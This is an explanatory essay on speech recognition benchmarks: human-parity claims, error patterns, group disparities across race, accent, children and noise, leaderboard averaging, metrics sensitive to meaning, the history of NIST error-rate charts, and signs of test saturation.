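Stolcke and Droppo found that people and the machine had trouble with the same speakers. The correlation between human and machine error rates was 0.65 across Switchboard speakers and 0.73 across CallHome speakers, or 0.80 without two CallHome speakers who spoke only briefly. The most common errors for both people and the machine mostly involved short words such as "it", "and" and "the", but this overlap is weak evidence of similarity because even random errors would often fall on common words.

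The main exception was the confusion of "uh" with "uh-huh". The machine transcribed a hesitation such as "uh" as a word like "uh-huh" 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, while the human transcribers did so four and five times. The two sound similar, but a speaker says "uh" to keep the floor, and a listener says "uh-huh" to tell the speaker to go on. Stolcke and Droppo think people rarely confuse the two because they keep track of whose turn it is to speak. The machine may also have confused them because, as the original parity paper suggested, its training transcripts labelled the two inconsistently.

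To look for subtler differences, Stolcke and Droppo ran a guessing game at a 2017 speech and signal processing conference in New Orleans. For each utterance, visitors saw the reference transcript beside the human and machine versions, with the errors highlighted, and had to pick the human version. They chose correctly in 188 of 353 trials (53%), which is not significantly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.12).

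Stolcke and Droppo call the experiment informal, and it was a fairly weak test. The playback didn't work, so the visitors couldn't listen to the recordings, and each trial showed only one utterance, so they couldn't judge a whole transcript. With 353 trials, the true success rate could be as high as 58%. Still, most of the visitors had some background in speech technology, and the organisers had told them about the "uh-huh" clue. If the machine had produced obvious nonsense, they would surely have done better.

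There was another clue that visitors could have used. The paper's breakdown of errors shows it, as percentages of the words in the reference. (The machine's totals match the first version of the paper, and rows don't always add up because of rounding.)

| Error | Switchboard, machine | Switchboard, people | CallHome, machine | CallHome, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 3.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
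| Missing word | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Added word | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 5.9 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 11.3 |

At least one news report described the pattern at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s Speech Recognition Tech Achieves Human Parity--Sort Of* compared the totals to a single benchmark score for a computer chip, which hides how the chip performs on different jobs. However, the article defined a deletion incorrectly.

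Mansfield and colleagues compared the machine's errors with people's in 2021, using Microsoft's transcripts. People were significantly more likely to leave a word out, and the machine to write a wrong one. The machine made 31% fewer omissions than people on Switchboard and 49% fewer on CallHome. On CallHome it also inserted content words (nouns, verbs and the like) three times as often as people did, and got them wrong 80% more often.

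Whether this matters depends on how the transcript is used. Omitting "uh-huh" does no harm in the minutes of a meeting, but a wrong noun may change what someone appears to have said. On CallHome, the machine produced about 65% more wrong and added words than people did, although it made slightly fewer errors in total. The machine's wrong words may also be harder to spot. Mansfield's team used a language model to measure how predictable each error was, and found that the machine tended more than people did to replace a surprising word with a more expected one.

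Mansfield and colleagues conclude that a machine may need a lower error rate than human transcribers to converse as well as people do. Listeners use words such as "um" and "uh-huh" to take turns and to follow a speaker who stumbles, but transcribers often leave these words out. A transcriber's omission is therefore poor evidence that people fail to hear the word.

### The case for Microsoft

The researchers did more than most to let others check their claim. They described how they measured human performance, including the clean-up, and shared the transcripts. Several of the objections above rely on data that Microsoft released. According to Interactive AI Magazine, the team also said in presentations that parity on one benchmark does not mean parity in every situation.

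The 2016 result supports the claim that the system transcribed these calls about as accurately as a large commercial vendor. In its announcement, the company replaced the vendor with "a person" and the two sets of calls with "a conversation", but the data supported neither change.

### Claims since 2017

*Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech* (Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel, 2020) reported an error rate of 5.0% on Switchboard from a system that ran only a second behind the speaker. Doing this live is an achievement, since earlier systems of this accuracy usually waited for the whole utterance. The "super-human" claim is harder to defend, because it rests on a human error rate of around 5.5%, halfway between Microsoft's figure and IBM's. Against IBM's best transcriber, the lead is 0.1 points, or about 20 words.

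IBM's 4.3% error rate on Switchboard in 2021 was more clearly below the human rate, though its researchers thought that familiar speakers and tuning on the test had helped. Their paper, *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, also reports results on other NIST tests, for which IBM had published human error rates in 2017.

| Test | Machine, 2021 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2000 | 4.3% | 5.1% |
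| CallHome, 2000 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| NIST 2002 | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| NIST 2003 | 7.2% and 5.9% on its two parts | 4.5% |
| NIST 2004 | 5.2% | 4.7% |

The machine equalled or beat people only on the two halves of the 2000 test, which IBM had used to tune its settings. People were ahead on the other three tests, by 0.3 points on the 2002 test, more than a point on the 2003 test and 0.5 points on the 2004 test. The differences in 2002 and 2004 could be noise, and tuning is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Still, someone who saw only the Switchboard row would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other tests. The CallHome result is more impressive, because four years earlier IBM's machine had been 3.5 points behind the same transcriber.

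By 2022 there was strong evidence, at least on Switchboard, that speech recognition systems could outperform paid transcribers. When Faria and colleagues rescored the results, an IBM research system came out about two points ahead of the better of two detailed human transcription services.

In July 2025 George Saon, who leads IBM's speech research and worked on both its 2017 and 2021 papers, said that every few years someone claims that speech recognition is solved and as good as people. He disagreed, citing overlapping voices, accents and background noise, according to Tech Brew's *Why IBM says speech recognition is not a fully solved problem* (2025). IBM had an interest in claiming that the problem was solved, since its model was at the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard when he spoke. It also had experience with harder speech, because McDonald's had tried its technology for drive-through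 orders for nearly three years before dropping it in 2024. Saon described sirens, passengers chatting in the car, and orders mixed up between two neighbouring lanes.

Current leaderboard scores can easily be mistaken for evidence of human parity. The best average word error rate on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026 was 5.42%. It isn't comparable to the human figures for Switchboard, although it looks close to them, because it comes from different recordings. A comparison requires people to transcribe the leaderboard's recordings under a stated procedure, and even then the scoring might not be fair. For example, the reference transcript for the VoxPopuli clip omits an opening "Thank you", so a person who correctly transcribed those words would get two errors, while a model that had learned to omit them would get none.

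## Testing beyond the benchmark

A modest change in the kind of speech can greatly raise a system's error rate, as the move from Switchboard to CallHome did for Microsoft's 2016 system. The increase can be much larger for a model whose training data resembled the familiar test. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on the easier part of LibriSpeech, on Common Voice, and on Fair-Speech, a collection in which Americans of several ethnic groups read the same prompts on mobile devices. The table gives word error rates in per cent for seven of the models.

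| Model | LibriSpeech | Common Voice | Fair-Speech | Increase, LibriSpeech to Fair-Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Speech 2B | 1.5 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 1.6 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Canary-Qwen | 1.6 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Wav2Vec2 | 1.8 | 22.7 | 32.2 | 30.4 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.9 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| Granite Speech 8B | 2.4 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Whisper small | 3.5 | 16.6 | 11.5 | 8.0 |

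The first four models' error rates are within 0.3 percentage points of one another on LibriSpeech but range from 4.7% to 32.2% on Fair-Speech. Wav2Vec2 learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech's training recordings, which probably explains most of the increase in its error rate on Fair-Speech. The smaller Granite model ranked first of the nine models on LibriSpeech and seventh on Fair-Speech.

### A test for each condition

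An evaluator can find out how systems cope with other speech in four steps.

1. List the conditions of use: who will speak, where, into what device and for how long. A school that wants to assess reading aloud should list young children, classroom noise and its pupils' accents. Rare conditions belong on the list if mistakes there would be costly.
2. Collect a test for each condition, from a source that supplied none of the training data. Real speakers are better than synthetic ones. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026), a study of spoken questions, found error rates of 7.9% to 17.1% on synthesised Nigerian-accented speech and 28.9% on recordings of real Nigerian speakers, though the sentences also differed.
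3. Report each result separately, with the number of speakers. If error rates vary between speakers as much as they did on Switchboard, a group of ten speakers gives a standard error of about 0.9 points.
4. Run every system on the familiar test as well, and compare how much each one loses. New material may be harder for everybody, so one system's loss means little by itself. A system that loses far more than its rivals probably fits the familiar test too closely.

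The final choice should still depend on the error rates in the new conditions, because a system that does badly on the original benchmark has less accuracy to lose. The larger Granite model lost slightly less accuracy than Whisper large-v3 between LibriSpeech and Fair-Speech, but it made more errors on Fair-Speech.

The effect of one condition can also depend on another. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate noise to Common Voice recordings, Qwen3-ASR's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for speakers with Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadians, from 4.6% to 3.9%. An evaluator who tested accents only without added noise, and noise only with Canadians, would have missed this.

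Testing each group on one dataset may not be enough either. The smaller Qwen3-ASR model had error rates of 8.8% for men and 3.6% for women on Fair-Speech, but 10.6% and 11.0% on Common Voice.

### Black and white speakers

The best-known study of this kind, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), tested commercial services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had recorded with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The researchers cut out passages of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They matched passages from the two groups by the speaker's age and sex and the length of the passage, which left 2,141 from each group and 19.8 hours in all. Without the matching, a difference in age, for example, could have caused a gap in error rates.

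Averaged across the five services, the error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest rates, 27% and 15%, and Apple the highest, 45% and 23%. Black men fared worst, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women. The gap was even wider among the worst transcripts, with error rates above 50% for 23% of the Black speakers' passages and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

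To find the cause, Koenecke and colleagues looked for short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age had both said. On 206 such pairs, the five services had an average word error rate of about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Since the words were identical, differences in vocabulary or grammar couldn't explain the gap. Three public language models also predicted the Black speakers' passages better, on average, than the white speakers'. The researchers concluded that the services had trouble with Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm, probably because the training data included too little speech from Black people.

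The main weakness of the design is that all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so some of the gap could be regional. One piece of evidence against this is that error rates rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a passage. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few of these features, the median error rate was 20%, close to Sacramento's 18%. However, Rochester had only 13 speakers. The published standard errors, around 0.4 points, also seem to be calculated as if passages were independent, although each person contributed dozens. This matters little for a gap of 16 points, but it makes the comparison between towns less certain.

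*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reduces regional variation by using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest. Across services from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM, the average error rate was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. IBM's service had an error rate of 21% for both groups but 35% for Mexican American speakers.

In more recent results from Ginjala and colleagues (April 2026), Black speakers had the highest error rate of seven ethnic groups on all nine models. How large the gap appears depends on whether it is calculated as a difference between error rates or as a ratio.

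| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Granite Speech 8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Qwen3-ASR's gap is much smaller than the 2020 study's in percentage points (5.7 against 16) but larger as a ratio (3.0 against 1.8). Neither comparison measures progress, because Qwen3-ASR was tested on read prompts, which are easier to transcribe than the interviews in the 2020 study.

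Ginjala and colleagues judge fairness by the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates, so they prefer the larger Granite model where ethnicity is the concern. But its error rate was higher than Qwen3-ASR's for all seven groups, so it is hard to see who would gain from that choice. They also advise reporting each group's error rate alongside the ratio, which would let a buyer notice the problem.

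### Accent, emotion, noise and conversation

Developers rarely check for differences between accents. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, counted 61 uses of English test sets in the technical reports for prominent recognisers, and only 12 involved tests meant to cover a range of accents. They then ran 16 models from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of accented English that the developers hadn't used. The average gap between a standard accent and the hardest accent in each set ranged from 9 to 26 points. (Picking the hardest accent makes these gaps larger than they would be for a typical one.)

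Newer models sometimes did much worse than older ones. On one test set, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than the preceding Whisper model for speakers whose English was influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language. MMS was an attempt to cover more than a thousand languages, which makes the result understandable, but it would have been an unpleasant surprise for anyone who had replaced Whisper with MMS. Canary-Qwen, one of the best models on the Open ASR Leaderboard, was 10.1 points worse than an earlier Whisper model for Nkore-influenced English.

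In Hume AI's July 2026 report, Ayllon and colleagues tested about 40 systems on four private sets: accented speech, emotional speech, speech over background sound, and two-person conversation. The table shows the range of error rates among the ten systems with the best overall averages.

| Condition | Error rates of the top ten |
|---|---|
| Native English accents | 4.4% to 7.0% |
| Second-language accents, such as Indian and Nigerian | 6.6% to 13.0% |
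| Sad, bored or anxious speech | 7.7% to 11.8% |
| Background music | 2.6% to 4.0% |
| Background noise, such as traffic or a crowd | 12.5% to 19.5% |
| Conversation | 6.5% to 8.8% |

All ten systems made more errors on excited or amused speech than on angry or fearful speech. ElevenLabs' Scribe, the best system overall, had error rates of 7.8% and 4.2%, respectively. Hume suspects that training data contain too little joyful speech. Laughter that partly covers the words could also explain the gap, and the benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

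Noise was four to five times as hard as music, so a single score for "background audio" would have been misleading. But the noisy clips and the music clips came from different videos, so the speech may also have differed. Adding each kind of sound to the same clean recordings would show how much the background matters.

The accent set has only 230 clips, ten for each of 23 accents, and lasts about an hour, so each accent gets under three minutes. The full set is enough to compare native with non-native speakers, but three minutes is far too little to rank systems on a single accent such as Nigerian English. The reference transcripts also began as machine output that at least three people corrected. Any errors they missed will slightly favour the models that made the drafts.

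### Children

Children's speech is even harder to recognise. In a competition that ended in April 2026, more than 800 people tried to build better recognisers for it, using about 515 hours of recordings. Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz report in *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti* that leading recognisers had error rates of 40% to 80% on children's speech. The winning entry had an error rate of 19.4%, less than half that of Whisper or of KidWhisper, a model trained on children's speech.

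The organiser then retrained the winning approach on more data. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* gives the new model's error rate as 31% at ages 3 and 4, 11% at 5 to 7, 10% at 8 to 11 and 5% from age 12. The last figure is weak evidence of how well the model would transcribe a teenager's conversation, because the recordings for that group consist of individual speech sounds. The task changed along with age, so the fall from 10% to 5% may have nothing to do with age.

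Classroom speech remained very difficult to transcribe. The winner, Kotaro Watanabe, first tried a model called Parakeet. Further training on children's speech cut its error rate from 32.0% to 23.5% on the competition's public leaderboard, but only from 56.8% to 56.1% on noisy classroom recordings. Watanabe's final system, built on Qwen3-ASR, had error rates of 18.9% on the leaderboard and 48.4% on the classroom recordings. A school that looked only at the leaderboard would expect about one word in five to be wrong, when the rate in noisy classrooms could be nearly one in two.

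Entrants' own checks often underestimated their error rates. ZFTurbo's *Qwen3 ASR Children Words* reports an error rate of 10.05% on recordings held back for validation and 20.37% on the competition's private test. The third-placed entrant also found that local and leaderboard scores differed significantly.

### Long recordings

Most of the Open ASR Leaderboard uses clips under 30 seconds, but a separate ranking covers longer recordings such as interviews and company calls. In March 2026, the models in that ranking were in quite a different order.

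| System | Short clips | Long recordings | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% | 4.3 |
| Canary-Qwen | 5.63% | 11.2% | 5.6 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% | 1.5 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 6.21% | 8.34% | 2.1 |
| Parakeet v3 | 6.32% | 10.7% | 4.4 |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 6.91% | 8.80% | 1.9 |
| Rev AI Fusion | 7.12% | 9.54% | 2.4 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% | 3.8 |

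The four commercial services (ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI, Speechmatics and Rev AI) lost 1.5 to 2.4 points, while the open models lost 3.8 to 5.6. *Open ASR Leaderboard* suggests several possible reasons, including how a system splits long recordings and whether its developers tuned it for this kind of material.

The two rankings differ in more than the length of their recordings. The long recordings include 159 hours from CORAAL, the collection of interviews Koenecke and colleagues used for their Black speakers, while the short clips include none of it. A cleaner test of length would give each system the same interviews twice, once whole and once in short pieces.

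CORAAL may have a large effect on the average. On the *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Whisper large-v3's error rate on long recordings was 6.43% in November 2025 and 11.2% by March 2026. The model hadn't changed, but the leaderboard had grown from 11 collections to 12. If CORAAL was the addition, and the average weights it equally with three other collections, Whisper's error rate on it must have been around 25%.

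### How an average is put together

The following numbers are invented. Two systems transcribe 100,000 words from four groups of speakers.

| Group | Words | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with the local accent | 80,000 | 4% | 6% |
| Adults with other native accents | 10,000 | 14% | 11% |
| Second-language speakers | 6,000 | 18% | 14% |
| Children | 4,000 | 25% | 20% |
| Average over words | 100,000 | 6.7% | 7.5% |
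| Average over groups | | 15.3% | 12.8% |

System A makes 6,680 errors and System B makes 7,540, so A has the lower average error rate per word. But B is more accurate for every group except the largest. A company that pays someone to correct each error would save money with A, while a public service that has to work for everyone has good reason to choose B.

On Common Voice, Whisper's large model had a lower overall error rate than its medium model (11.0% against 12.6%). But the large model's error rate was higher for speakers with African accents (13.0% against 11.5%) and much higher for those with Indian accents (19.0% against 13.2%).

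The last two rows of the invented table show the usual ways of averaging. An average over words pools the words from all the test sets, as testers do within a single set, so the largest set dominates. An average over test sets gives each set's error rate equal weight.

The choice of average can change which system ranks first. On Hume's benchmark, Scribe has a lower error rate than Qwen3-ASR (6.72% versus 7.43%) when the four sets count equally. But conversation makes up 15.4 of the roughly 18 hours, and Qwen3-ASR has the lower error rate on conversation (6.45% versus 7.32%). If each set's word count is proportional to its hours, averaging over words would give about 6.6% for Qwen3-ASR and 7.2% for Scribe.

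Weighting test sets equally is also a choice. The Open ASR Leaderboard's short-clip ranking averages eight sets, two of which are parts of LibriSpeech, so LibriSpeech's audiobooks get a quarter of the weight although they make up about 6% of the hours. If sets were weighted by word count instead, financial calls from SPGISpeech would get well over half the weight. Neither mix is likely to match what a particular buyer records. Someone with the separate results can multiply each error rate by the share of words they expect from that condition and add the products.

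### Losing a "not" and losing an "uh"

Suppose a doctor says "do not uh take both pills". One system leaves out "uh" and another leaves out "not". Under plain word error rate, each system makes one error in six words, or 16.7%, though only the second error could hurt someone. Most normalisers would delete the "uh" before scoring, so leaving it out would no longer count as an error, but leaving out "not" would still count no more than leaving out "pills".

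Speech recognisers often get names wrong. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Whisper got 17.1% of words wrong on one set of synthesised Nigerian-accented questions, but it altered 43.8% of the names and similar items in them. The check required the exact wording, so some of these changes may be harmless differences in spelling. On the real Nigerian recordings, the word error rate was much higher, but the share of altered names was slightly lower, at about 41%. Word error rate was therefore a poor guide to how often Whisper altered names.

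The reference transcript can also leave out what a user needs. In the main track of the children's competition, the correct transcript of "eye doh-noh" was "I don't know". That suits a teacher who wants to know what a child meant, but a speech therapist needs the mispronunciation. So the organisers ran a second track, in which models transcribed the sounds and were scored on how many phonetic symbols they got wrong.

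Researchers have proposed measures that account for meaning. *Beyond Word Error Rate* cites one called semantic distance, which uses a language model to turn each transcript into a list of numbers and measures how far apart the lists are. Writing "doctor" for "physician" adds little to the distance. But dropping a "not" can also add little, because the two sentences share almost all their words. Another approach is to ask a language model whether each error changes the meaning.

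Task success is closer to what users care about. The spoken-question study compared a question-answering system's answers from the correct text with its answers from the transcript. Flasterstein and colleagues similarly argue that a model with an error rate of 20% or 30% may still be useful in a children's reading test, where the software already knows the passage. They recommend testing it in that setting first.

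These measures are harder to reproduce than a word count. A score from a language model can change when its owner updates the model, and nobody can repeat the measurement once the old version is gone. Task success also depends on the rest of the system. In the spoken-question study, the same transcripts hurt the results more with some methods of finding answers than with others.

Model judges also make mistakes. When Hume compared seven of them with human listeners on how expressive synthetic speech sounded, the average correlation was 0.47. It fell to 0.25 when items whose text or instructions revealed the right answer were excluded. Checking a transcript against a reference is more like those easier items, since the judge is given the answer. Even so, the language-model normaliser in mu-bench erased about one in twenty significant errors.

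An evaluator can reduce these problems by using a judge model whose weights anyone can download, publishing its instructions and verdicts, and also reporting word error rate. It is often simpler to list the words that matter for the task, such as negations, numbers, doses and names, before running any system. A short script can then count how many of them appear correctly in each transcript, and anyone with the transcripts and the list will get the same result.

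## Reading error rates over time

NIST's chart of error rates since the late 1980s is the usual picture of progress in speech recognition. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page displays it, and a slide titled *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* preserves the labels of a 1999 version. Each line shows the error rate on one task, such as read newspaper sentences, news broadcasts or telephone conversations. The vertical axis runs from 1% to 100% with 10% halfway up, so halving an error rate moves a line down by the same distance wherever it starts. On most tasks, the error rate starts high and falls for a few years, then NIST moves to a harder task and a new line starts near the top.

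| Task | Earlier | Later | Average fall per year | Same recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | about 20%, late 1980s | 3.6%, 1991 | 35% | no |
| Switchboard, early research | near 67%, 1994 | 43%, 1996 | 20% | unclear |
| Broadcast News | 16.2%, 1997 | 13.5%, 1998 | 17% | no |
| EARS telephone test | 27.8%, 2002 | 13.5%, 2004 | 30% | yes |
| Switchboard test of 2000 | 19.3%, 2000 | 5.8%, 2016 | 7% | yes |

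The first two rows come from Lippmann and the third from *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998). The early Switchboard dates are approximate. According to ISIP, the best system in an April 1995 evaluation had already reached a 43% error rate.

A smooth decline in error rates can consist of a few large improvements. Makhoul and Schwartz (1994), in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, report that error rates in the ARPA programme fell by a factor of five in five years. By their account, modelling each sound in the context of its neighbours roughly halved the error rate, and so did adding information about how the sound was changing. Modelling the effects of one word on the next cut errors by about 20%, as did better statistical smoothing. If these gains combined fully, they would reduce the error rate about sixfold.

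### Mistakes in reading the chart

A fall from 10% to 5% and a fall from 2% to 1% look identical on NIST's chart because both halve the error rate. In a 10,000-word transcript, the first saves 500 corrections and the second saves 100. Relative change is useful for comparing research on tasks of different difficulty, but someone who pays for corrections needs the number of words. Percentage points can also mislead, because the same relative gain looks larger when the starting error rate is higher. *Progress in Recognizing Conversational Telephone Speech*, by Peskin, Gillick and colleagues, reports that Dragon Systems cut its error rate on one set of Switchboard calls from 43.9% to 34.3% in about a year, a drop of 9.6 points, or 22%. The same relative gain on Resource Management, starting from 3.6%, would be only 0.8 points.

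Readers can also easily mistake progress on one task for progress in speech recognition as a whole. By 1991 the best error rate on Resource Management was 3.6% with the word-pair grammar, but 17% without it. Early attempts at Switchboard, around 1993, had error rates between 80% and 100%. One reason was that conversational speech is harder to recognise than read speech. In an experiment Lippmann describes, people held telephone conversations and later read transcripts of them aloud. A recogniser got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversations and 28.8% in the readings.

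A trend line through results from different test sets mixes progress with changes in difficulty. Dragon's improved system had error rates of 34.3%, 36.1% and 39.1% on three sets of Switchboard calls and 50.3% on CallHome. If Dragon had published only the old system's 43.9% and the improved system's CallHome result, a line between them would have wrongly suggested that the technology had got worse.

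To compare error rates over time, the computing time allowed must also stay the same. *EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) reports that the best error rate on the EARS telephone test in 2003 was 17.4% with unlimited time and 25.9% for systems that had to keep up with the speaker. A chart that switched between these two conditions would show a large jump even if the underlying methods had not changed.

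### The 2010 claim of a plateau

In the blog essay *Rest in Peas* (2010), Robert Fortner declared that speech recognition accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001", a claim he based mainly on NIST's chart. He wrote that accuracy had stopped at 80%, compared with as much as 98% for people, and that neither more data nor more computing power had helped. He added that researchers at Carnegie Mellon had checked again in 2006 and found no change, that DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, and that no project in Microsoft Research's speech group still aimed for human accuracy.

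Fortner's explanation was that recognisers choose the most likely words, but the meaning of a sentence often depends on an unusual one, which the system replaces with something more common. There are far too many possible sentences for any collection of text to cover. He quoted leading researchers, apparently Baker, Deng and colleagues (2009), as conceding that nobody could collect separate data for every type of speech. He concluded that the approach of the previous two decades had reached a dead end.

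Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, replied in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He argued that speech recognition was a tool that could be useful without human-level understanding. He said that an accuracy figure meant little without context, and that companies could tune telephone systems to above 90% accuracy. He agreed that DARPA had cut some funding in 2001, mainly for dialogue systems, but said that the agency had later started a large project on speech and text in several languages and that thousands of researchers were still at work.

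Most of this didn't address Fortner's claim, which was about open conversation. Fortner had already accepted that recognisers did well on narrow tasks such as spoken numbers. Pieraccini made his best point almost as an aside at the end: "some smart kid from a university somewhere" might find a better recipe.

The results of EARS were much stronger evidence against a plateau in 2001. DARPA wanted a fivefold cut in telephone error rates in five years, or about 27% a year, which is roughly the pace Makhoul and Schwartz had reported for the earlier programme. DARPA measured progress on a fixed set of recordings and did not release the transcripts or detailed results. The baseline from 2002 systems was 27.8%. The target for 2003 was 22.2%, and the best system reached 17.4%. The target for 2004 was 15.6%, and Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005) reported 13.5%. The error rate on the same recordings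 had therefore halved in the two years after it had supposedly stopped falling. Some of the improvement came from more training data, including 2,000 hours of calls from the new Fisher collection. The test calls came from the same collection, so the gain on other kinds of conversation may have been smaller. Still, the improvement contradicts the claim that more data made no difference.

Neural networks then made the prediction of a dead end look much worse. Researchers had largely given up on them for speech in the 1990s, but groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM revived them from around 2009, according to the encyclopedia article *Speech Recognition*. Li Deng of Microsoft, one of the authors of the 2009 review, took part in the revival. Wizwand's *Speech Recognition on Hub5'00 Full (test)*, an online list of results, includes these entries from 2014 for NIST's 2000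 telephone test, with Switchboard and CallHome combined:

| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Older statistical system | 25.8% |
| Statistical system with a neural network | 18.4% |
| Deep Speech, trained on Switchboard only | 25.9% |
| Deep Speech, trained on Switchboard and Fisher | 16.0% |

Deep Speech was no better than the older system until it was trained on the Fisher calls, so the new method succeeded partly because of data from a programme that had ended before Fortner wrote. Two years later, Microsoft announced human parity, though Fortner had thought its researchers had given up.

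### When the measurements stop

NIST tested telephone conversations in 2003 and 2004 and lists tests on meetings up to 2009, contrary to Fortner's claim that it last tested conversational speech in 2002. But the regular English telephone series did stop after 2004. Anyone looking at the chart in 2010 would have seen its line end well above human error rates, and could easily have concluded that progress had stopped too. The newer lines were higher still. In 2007 the best error rate on conference meetings recorded with distant microphones was 40.6%, according to Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo, in *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation*.

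Progress probably did slow down, though. On the Switchboard test, the error rate fell from 19.3% in 2000 to IBM's 8.0% in 2015, an average fall of about 6% a year, compared with 30% a year during EARS. DARPA had hoped for 5.6% on its telephone set by 2007, but IBM's recogniser was still at 8.0% on NIST's 2004 telephone test in 2017 and reached 5.2% in 2021. The recordings are not the same, but it is hard to explain a gap of more than ten years by more difficult calls.

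Fortner was therefore wrong about 2001, but he may have been right that little was improving when he wrote. There was no annual test between 2005 and 2010, so nobody can say how much of the slowdown was real. His larger mistake was to treat a slow period for one family of methods as a permanent limit, even though an error curve can't show whether a better method is about to appear.

### When a test is saturated

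A curve can also flatten because the measured error rate is near the lowest value the test allows. Woodland wrote in 2004 that mistakes and doubtful passages in the reference transcripts keep the measured rate above zero, however good the system is. In this invented example, the system's true error rate halves at each step, while the reference transcripts add a constant two percentage points.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 9 |
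|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 16% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Measured error rate | 18% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Measured fall since the previous test | | 44% | 40% | 33% | 25% |

Research seems to be slowing down, although it is continuing at the same pace. The EARS groups proposed scoring only the passages where two independent human transcripts agreed. They said this tended to lower every error rate by a roughly constant amount.

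A test is saturated when it no longer separates the systems people want to compare. A reader can check for this in two ways:

1. **Compare the gap with the error bars.** Use a paired test on the first- and third-ranked systems. If the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, the test can't reliably order the leaders. (Comparing only first and second place would give a false alarm whenever two rivals happened to be equally good.)
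2. **Compare the errors with the answer key.** Correct a sample of the references and score the best system again. If half or more of its errors disappear, the test is measuring the references as much as the system.

The cut-offs of third place and one half are rules of thumb, and an organiser could reasonably choose others. Either condition is enough. Adding speakers can fix the first problem, and correcting the references can fix the second.

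On the easier part of LibriSpeech, the three best models in the April 2026 comparison by Ginjala and colleagues had error rates of 1.5%, 1.6% and 1.6%. The set has 5.4 hours of speech, or about 50,000 words, so a gap of 0.1 points is about 50 words. Even if errors on different words were independent, the 95% margin on each score would be about 0.1 points. LibriSpeech therefore meets the first condition for the top models, though it still separates them from the small version of Whisper, at 3.5%. The second condition is less certain. Codesota's online guide, *Speech Recognition Benchmarks*, puts modern systems at 1.5% to 2% and calls this close to the noise in the transcripts. But Lippmann's limit for mistakes in transcripts of read newspaper sentences was 0.4%, and if LibriSpeech is similar, most of the remaining errors are recognition errors.

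Switchboard met the second condition by 2022, when Faria and colleagues halved IBM's error rate by correcting the references and the scoring rules. Record error rates on the test had also become very close. *wer are we*, a community list of published results, shows 5.1% in September 2017, 5.0% that December and 4.9% in April 2020, a total drop of about 40 word errors.

The *Open ASR Leaderboard* is a mixed case. On 27 March 2026, the top three systems for short English clips had error rates of 5.42%, 5.47% and 5.52%, and the top ten were within 0.63 points of one another. With more than 170 hours of speech, even a gap of 0.1 points might be statistically significant for those recordings. But Oh found that dropping one of the eight test sets could reverse the order of about a third of the pairs he examined on an earlier version. The VoxPopuli test set almost certainly meets the second condition,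 since its references have mistakes in about 3% of the words and the best open models score between 5.4% and 5.8%. The leaderboard as a whole still shows a clear difference between the leader and Whisper large-v3, at 7.44%. The top systems are further apart in its ranking for long recordings, with 1.5 points between first and third place.

Benchmarks for language models saturate in the same way, often much faster.

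### Retiring a test and keeping the record

Saturation is a good reason to stop ranking systems by a test, unless repairing the test takes less work than replacing it. Repair gets harder as systems approach human accuracy. Fiscus and colleagues explain that doubtful passages then account for more of the errors, and an organiser needs either very large test sets or painstakingly checked references. They give this as background to NIST's move to testing on meetings, which began well before the news broadcast test was saturated, when error rates on it were still about six times those of people.

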